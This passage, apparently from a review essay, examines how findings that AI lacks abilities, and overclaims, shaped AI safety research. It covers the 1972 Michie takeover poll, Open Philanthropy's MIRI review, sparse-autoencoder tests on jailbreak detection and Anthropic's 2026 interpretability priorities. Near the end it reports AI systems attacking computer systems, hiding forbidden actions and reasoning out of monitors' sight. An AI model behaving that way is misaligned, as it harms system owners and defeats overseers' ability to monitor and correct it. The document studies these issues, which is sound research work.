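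Bowman's examples of old models standing in for new ones support the first step. The case for the last two is also good. A model can be useful to its operator while it harms someone else, yet researchers who dislike how companies use a model may be tempted to stress its weaknesses. Suppose they tell a company that the model it uses to sort job applications doesn't understand language. The company can reply that the sorting saves its staff many hours. It may then dismiss the same researchers' evidence that the model is biased against some applicants, because the bias is harder for the company to see than the time saved and costs it little by comparison.

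The second and third steps have less support. Bowman argues that nobody can prepare for more capable systems without an accurate picture of today's, or persuade outsiders to act while denying progress. This is plausible, but he has no measurements, such as a survey showing that people who read pessimistic papers worry less. He also notes that one foundation had already spent more than $200 million on potential catastrophic risks from AI, and that the people doing this work had little contact with language researchers. Underclaiming among language researchers had therefore not stopped safety work from starting elsewhere, though it may have kept some useful specialists out.

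Later events suggest the same conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the models in published papers were falling further behind the best available ones. Over the same period, several American states passed laws on the most capable models, and developers tied safeguards to tests of ability. Underclaiming did not prevent these laws or safeguards, perhaps because officials could try the models themselves, but it could have delayed them.

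There is very little direct evidence of how findings of absence affect safety research. Newspapers covered Apple's 2025 paper on the limits of reasoning models, but press coverage does not show that a government or funder changed its plans. Researchers could get better evidence by showing a paper that reports a missing ability to a random half of a group of officials, then asking all of them how much they would spend on safety. No such study seems to have been published.

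Bowman's case for accuracy applies even if fears about advanced AI are mistaken. An honest account of what systems can do would then help to correct those fears, free money for other uses and make needless regulation less likely. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He proposes no such rule for successes because researchers usually retest those on each new generation of models but rarely retest failures.

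### The effect of overclaiming

Exaggerating what AI can do is dangerous too. Bowman warns that it can encourage people to use systems recklessly where mistakes do serious harm. He cites a prominent 2018 paper that he thinks severely overstated its results by claiming machine translation had reached human quality. A hospital that believed such a claim might use machine translation for instructions on taking medicine without having anyone check the translations.

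Overclaiming can also draw attention to the wrong danger. In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, Powell (2023) argues that many researchers are so preoccupied with machines that match human intelligence that they neglect harms that could occur sooner. This is a fair warning about how to divide a limited budget, but distant dangers can still be real. How early to prepare for them depends on how long the preparation takes as well as when the dangerous ability is likely to arrive.

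Inflated predictions also helped provoke the harsh ALPAC and Lighthill reviews of 1966 and 1973, although ALPAC's decisive argument was about the supply of translators. Lighthill wrote that the failure of the boldest predictions had embarrassed even AI researchers who had expected less.

Lighthill received letters predicting superhuman machines by 2000, and he treated them as further examples of wild predictions. But the worry that people could lose control of machines also starts from the idea that machines might surpass people. A reader Lighthill persuaded could easily dismiss the danger along with the promise. The predicted date was wrong, but that alone was no reason to put off thinking about the danger.

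In his comment on Lighthill's survey, Longuet-Higgins warned of a different danger, that automation cut off from cognitive science (the study of how people think) might injure human society in many ways. Even quite limited machines could do this if the people who installed them did not understand their effects on the people who had to use them. Someone who accepted Lighthill's whole forecast could therefore still have reason to worry about automation.

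### The poll and the conference of 1972

In the early 1970s, some AI researchers were already worried that machines might take over. In *Nature* on 23 February 1973, Michie reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called it "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Even so, most thought that success in AI would enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

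According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, respondents were split roughly evenly between expecting a computer to reach adult human intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50 years. Those who said 20 years were clearly wrong. The 50-year answer, which pointed to 2022, was much closer, though how close depends on what counts as adult human intelligence.

The poll has serious weaknesses as evidence. Michie did not report how many people answered the question about a takeover, or what "substantial" meant. Even if the respondents were a random sample of the field, the margin of error on "about half" would be 12 percentage points with 67 answers and 22 points with 20 answers. But with 20 answers, about ten people in a small field would still have thought the risk was more than negligible.

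AI Impacts could not tell whether Michie had run the poll himself. Powell's archival research suggests that he did, since he had used the same questions at a conference he organised in June 1972. Ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. They listed dangers that included:

- losing freedom by handing decisions to machines;
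- losing control of systems too complex to understand;
- giving new tools to "political megalomaniacs";
- cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence.

Michie's *Nature* article described possible remedies, such as auditing computer programs and writing programs to help people understand other programs. But the group jointly concluded that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, a conclusion that committed nobody to further work. McCarthy thought it was "too early to speculate". Powell finds this disingenuous, because the group had just spent several days speculating, often accurately.

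Powell attributes McCarthy's position partly to his optimism. McCarthy expected AI to help people understand the consequences of different policies, so future machines might solve the problem better than the people at the conference could. This complicates Bowman's argument, since people can put off safety work because they expect AI to become very capable, as well as because they think it is weak.

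### Whether the cuts delayed work on AI risk

The best evidence that findings of absence affected safety research is the change in Michie's plans. In April 1971 he proposed a conference on "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher", entirely about threats such as unemployment and military dangers. By June 1972 the title referred to "social implications" instead, and the group's report gave roughly equal space to benefits and risks. In the meantime, Lighthill had started his inquiry and submitted his survey. Powell suggests that the threat to Michie's funding might have influenced the change. This is plausible, because a scientist defending a laboratory has little reason to publish a list of the dangers of its research.

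After the conference, Michie asked for £4,000 to study the subject for two years, about eight times what Lighthill had charged for his survey. He also tried to hold another conference in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not get the money or the participants.

The cuts do not explain the lack of interest, though they might explain why money was short. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a banker and the only member of the group from outside computing, told Michie that the others had shown little support for a longer study. Several of them worked in the United States, where Lighthill's council had no say over their grants. The council had not paid for the first conference either.

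The evidence is therefore too limited to tell whether the cuts delayed work on AI risk. It is also unclear how much an earlier start would have helped. The group expected machine intelligence to come from handwritten programs, but Powell points out that many of the harms they predicted later came from neural networks. Methods for understanding handwritten programs might have been of little use for neural networks, though Michie's idea of auditing would have carried over better.

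### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Safety research has also received negative reviews. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, assessed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied mathematical questions about how a very capable AI system should reason. The foundation asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to review MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that MIRI's research programme had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other work the foundation could support.

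These claims were about present performance and relative worth, and the foundation did not rule out the method succeeding later. It gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations, partly in recognition of MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the problem. In 2017 it granted a further $3.75 million over three years, partly because of a very favourable outside review of a MIRI paper on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. One favourable review is not much evidence, and the foundation remained sceptical overall. But MIRI had been able to carry on long enough to produce a result that helped persuade the foundation to give more.

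### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what an AI model is doing from its internal activity. One of their main tools is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second neural network that learns to describe this activity at each moment using a few features from a long list. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people could understand, such as deception.

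Nobody knows the true list of concepts inside a language model, so it is hard to check whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tested whether the tool helped to detect harmful requests, including those that used kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. Detectors based on a few of the autoencoder's features did worse than a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that adds up the model's internal signals with fixed weights. The features did help the team to find misleading patterns in its data quickly, but the researchers thought they could probably have found these patterns another way.

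The team gave less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment". Its claims were mainly about how well the method currently worked and how useful it was, but it also doubted that anyone could fix all the method's flaws and thought the method was unlikely to transform the field soon. The team's members were experts who had put a lot of work into the method and had good reason to want a better result, so their verdict is more credible than a similar one from a rival would have been.

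Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not have beaten the linear probe on this task. If so, the test had low sensitivity, and failing it was weak evidence against the tool. A member of the team replied that the decision rested on several failed applications and on problems with the features themselves.

Both points can be right. Suppose there is an even chance that sparse autoencoders are a major advance, and that a major advance would still fail 70 percent of tests like this one, while a lesser tool would fail them all. One failure lowers the chance that they are a major advance from 50 to 41 percent, and four independent failures lower it to 19 percent. But the published failures were not fully independent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods did as well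 as sparse autoencoders, but two of its five authors had worked on the Google DeepMind study.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided Marks's objection by creating artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs they tested found only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although they reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data. This result is stronger evidence of a fault in the tool, to the extent that the artificial data resembles a real model. It also shows how a respectable score on the usual measure could have made researchers too optimistic.

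Work on sparse autoencoders continued elsewhere. Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out other uses for them, and *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the same research, called more ambitious versions reasonable to pursue. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included a new kind of sparse autoencoder. The Google DeepMind team pulled back further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems where it could measure progress directly.

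### An older finding in doubt

Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because of an earlier finding of absence. They had concluded that most neurons, the basic units of a network, could not be interpreted individually, because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even on the most generous measure.

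In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence, and blames weak tools and design faults in older networks. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and helped find the example that persuaded many researchers. Using better tools, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the units examined in Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, have one main function.

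If this is right, the field spent years building tools for a problem it mostly did not have, which is one of the harms of underclaiming that Bowman describes. But Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job. The two percentages also come from different models and different methods of judging. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a start-up that would benefit from a hopeful answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying the company or partnering with it. Outside researchers could test the claim by using the explanations to predict how each neuron will respond to new text.

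### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work. On 3 December 2026 the team announced that it was now concentrating on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete explanation had proved difficult, while methods for translating a model's internal activity into text were improving. Anthropic already uses such methods to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

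The team's reasons were mostly about urgency. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Claude Mythos 5.2 was also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning could miss more of what it was doing.

Like Schwartz at DARPA, the researchers were judging relative worth, but they judged their own work and published their reasons. They did not claim that a full explanation was impossible. They are continuing basic research on how models think and generalise, along with the work on monitoring and on the causes of bad behaviour.

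The decision looks sensible for one team, but Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar one. If every large team makes the same choice, pessimism about a full explanation could become self-fulfilling. A funder could guard against this fairly cheaply by supporting one or two groups that keep pursuing the original goal.
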